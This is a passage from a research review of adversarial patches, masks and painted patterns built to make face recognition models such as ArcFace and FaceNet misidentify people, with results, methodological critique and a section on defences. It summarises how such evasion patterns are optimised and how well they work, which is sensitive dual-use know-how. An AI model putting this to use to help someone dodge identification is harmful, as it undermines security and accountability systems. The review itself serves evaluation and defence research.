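| A stranger's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

GaP scored 86.4% on an unseen model, but using a stranger's forehead without any optimisation scored 68.2% on the same model. The ArcFace result is better evidence of what the search adds.

Ten people then wore the patch in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63.4% to 71.6% of frames and FaceNet in 92.0% to 99.4%. Kaznacheev and colleagues give no rates for the same people without the patch. They call the patch universal, but their algorithm takes two photographs of one person as input. They also don't say whether all ten participants wore the same pattern.

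A per-frame rate can also overstate protection. In the corridor test, the system recognised people wearing a stranger's lower face in only about 30% of frames but still identified most of them at some point during their walk. ArcFace recognised GaP wearers in a similar share of frames, so a system that combines frames might identify many of them too.

### How much the face model contributes

These results suggest that an attacker can avoid recognition without a 3D face model, at least when the wearer roughly faces the camera. The forehead is fairly flat, so a flat overlay approximates it reasonably well. A cloth mask that stretches over the nose and jaw is harder to simulate this way.

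Like AT3D, GaP benefits from restricting its search. When Kaznacheev and colleagues dropped the symmetry requirement, success on ArcFace fell from 80.7% to 65.4%. Every symmetric pattern was still available, so the requirement must have helped by making good patterns easier to find. A simple geometric rule can therefore provide some of the benefit that AT3D gets from its coefficients.

How much a 3D model improves dodging depends on the rest of the attack. In the Face3DAdv tests with tilting heads, simulating 3D variations raised the average dodging rate of eyeglass patches on unseen models from 65.6% to 81.9% when the attack optimized pixels, but only from 94.3% to 96.3% when it used the face generator. *Protego* also gained little from fitting its protective pattern to each face in 3D. The share of a person's stored photographs retrieved by a search fell from 20.51% to 18.09%, and the fitting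 helped most with extreme poses and expressions.

Skipping the 3D model may also make simulations less reliable. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) optimised painted stripes and chevrons to work on any face, using software that locates the regions of the face but doesn't reconstruct its shape. In flat simulations, the best pattern reduced the average accuracy of four recognition models to 29.2%. On 20 real people photographed in five poses, the same four models averaged 76.2%, and all ten models tested averaged 80.2%, compared with 99.5% without paint. The missing 3D shape may explain part of the gap, but the real photographs were also sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which makes recognition easier.

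Two versions of FaceNet were the easiest models to fool in the real photographs, with accuracies of 48.7% and 55.3%, while three transformer models stayed above 90%. GaP's success on FaceNet is therefore weak evidence that it would work on newer systems.

### Defences and their costs

Zolfi and colleagues propose training recognition models on faces with adversarial masks, both universal and personal, but they did not test this defence. Kilany and Mahfouz report that training face verification models on adversarial examples has often made them less accurate on ordinary photographs, because it distorts the embedding space. The defender would also need varied examples, since a mask's pattern depends on the model it was computed for.

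A system could instead ignore the mask and rely on the upper face. In Help Net Security's *Researchers defeat facial recognition systems with universal face mask*, Zolfi said this makes models less accurate even for people without masks, and called the approach unsatisfactory for now. It would also not stop attacks that use a forehead patch or eyeglasses. Zolfi also suggested generating the missing lower face from the upper face, but this needs different models and more computing power for each recognition.

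The defence that the team did test uses their own fitting method to cover the worn mask with a picture of a plain blue one. In the corridor recordings, this raised the share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer from 5.72% to 57.3%. The system recognised people wearing real blue masks in 53.04% of frames and people without masks in 74.83%, so the defence removes the effect of the pattern but does not make up for the face being covered.
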